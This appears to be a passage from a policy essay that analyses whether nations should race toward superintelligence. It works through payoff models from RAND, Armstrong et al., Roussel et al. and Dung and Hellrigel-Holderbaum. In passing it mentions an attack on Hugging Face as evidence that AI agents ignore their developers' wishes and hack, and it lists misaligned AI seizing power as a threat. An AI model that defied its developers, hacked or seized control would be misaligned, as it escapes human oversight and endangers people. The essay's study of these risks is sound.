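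This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work. But that conclusion depends on mutual restraint being ten times as good as a mutual race. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed 50%.

They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It builds because 10% is the smaller risk. Stopping would make sense only if an agreement reduced the 20% to below 10%, which might well be possible but would take more than a promise.

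*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, answers a common argument against a halt. It quotes Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence can't prevent an AI race unless people put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". Let W be the value of winning, D how bad losing control would be, and q the chance that building leads to losing control. If neither side builds, the value is zero. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so it is a mistake if q exceeds W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

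How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because the rival is holding back. Ash could reply that the rival might be building in secret, which would make the fear of losing matter a great deal. The post agrees that verification and assurance are the hard part. A commenter adds that leaders may value winning more than the author expects, because superintelligence could greatly extend their lives.

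Aschenbrenner's better reply, in a passage the post quotes, is that governments worried enough about AI to want a treaty will also understand how much they could gain by breaking it. In the RAND model, A − B would then rise along with c, so the countries might stay in a prisoner's dilemma. The attack on Hugging Face could have raised both, since it was evidence that AI agents can ignore their developers' wishes and that they are good at hacking.

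Which effect is larger probably depends on what frightens governments. A serious accident might increase their fear of AI more than their ambition, while a rival's successful cyberattack would probably increase their ambition more.

### Close races and large leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. The danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

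More surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about each other, because a team that knows a rival is level with it knows that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Information about a rival's progress may therefore make an unrestrained race worse, which is a problem for plans that rely on openness. Even if ending a race requires information about compliance, an inspector can confirm that a country is keeping a treaty without revealing how good its models are.

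*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Let C be the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

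| Outcome | States level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A large lead removes the need for trust, because the leader can safely pause first. Both states also pause at a lower C than they would if they were level. But if the laggard is only moderately worried, it races while the leader waits, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan as well as Amodei's.

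The model supports a slowdown better than a long halt. In it, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, with no risk of losing control, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence with perfect care. The careful strategy in the RAND study also ends in AGI. Neither study compares racing with a halt on superintelligence that lasts for decades, which MIRI's treaty might require.

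Roussel and colleagues think governments may soon consider C high enough to pause. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and some members of the Trump administration have since dismissed the same warnings as alarmist, so the claim about governments needs newer evidence. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but that is no reason to reject the mathematics.

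### The case against racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum appeal only to national self-interest in arguing against racing. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI could seize power, people could misuse aligned AI, a rival could start a preventive war, many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, and people could gradually hand over control to AI that does what they ask. Solving alignment would remove only the first.

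Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each risk has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is about 23%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. The risks aren't actually independent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some may offset each other, since AI that is easier to control is also easier to misuse. But the example shows why solving alignment might not make a race safe.

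Addressing most of the other dangers requires laws, diplomacy or changes in institutions. These take time and some public discussion, and a race allows little of either. Aschenbrenner could answer that advanced AI might help people make better decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that it could help with political deliberation, but they doubt that better software alone would get China and the United States to agree.

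They then present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After describing the risks, they reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). To escape the dilemma by accounting for risk, they would have to reduce the payoff for racing alone to below 3. They could reasonably do so, since a country can lose control of its AI even if no other country is racing.

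Instead, they rely mostly on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. They say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will. Their case therefore depends on what China does, and the evidence that the Chinese government isn't racing now is better than the evidence about what it would do later.

Rendall and colleagues emphasise that a race could weaken nuclear stability. A country that feared falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Nobody can count AI abilities the way they count missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. If one had secretly hacked the other's weapons, the victim could enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was.

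The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes a more favourable view of speed in a chapter, cited by Rendall and colleagues, on how accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. The volume it appears in, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, there is a case for getting through that period quickly. But reaching AGI sooner helps only if AGI makes the balance of power clearer, and a system that improves every few months might make it less clear.

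The race may also be impossible to win decisively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that each new generation of AI may be only slightly better than the last. Military dominance might then require a lead of many generations, which a rival could prevent by stealing models or copying their answers. This weakens the case for racing, because coming second would be less disastrous. Supporters of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a large one.

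If nobody knows which of these premises is right, a government might prefer a policy that doesn't depend on the answer. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its later options open, rather than on winning the race or restricting progress. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it offers little protection against an American company losing control of its own AI.

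### Why short timelines cut both ways

Short timelines leave little time for a treaty. Even MIRI's 120-day deadline for locating large chip clusters begins only after governments have agreed.

The RAND study gives a more general reason why short timelines make cooperation harder. When countries choose repeatedly, each can be careful for as long as the other is, because by cheating now it would lose the benefits of cooperating later. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, it has less future cooperation to lose. In the example with a cost of 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating against a careful rival. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and countries commit to one strategy until it does, both will stay careful as long as this earns each of them about 1.6 more a year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, staying careful has to earn them 14 more a year. But faster AI companies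 may well earn more before AGI arrives, in which case the countries won't cooperate at all unless they fear the risks more or can punish cheating.

But racing gives alignment researchers less time too. If it doubles the speed of development, as in an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that the newer AI will be better at alignment research, but a faster schedule also leaves people less time to check its work.

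A race also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range of capabilities the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show a developer that it is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A country that has decided it must not stop will continue even when its tests show how much danger it is in.

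Short timelines therefore raise both r, because a treaty is less likely to be ready, and q, because alignment is less likely to be ready. A higher r favours racing and a higher q favours halting, so the date alone can't settle which is better. To justify racing, someone who expects AGI in 2027 also needs to argue that researchers can solve alignment faster than diplomats can negotiate inspections.

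If AGI is 20 years away, neither side has to rush, and today's lead is poor evidence of who will build it first.
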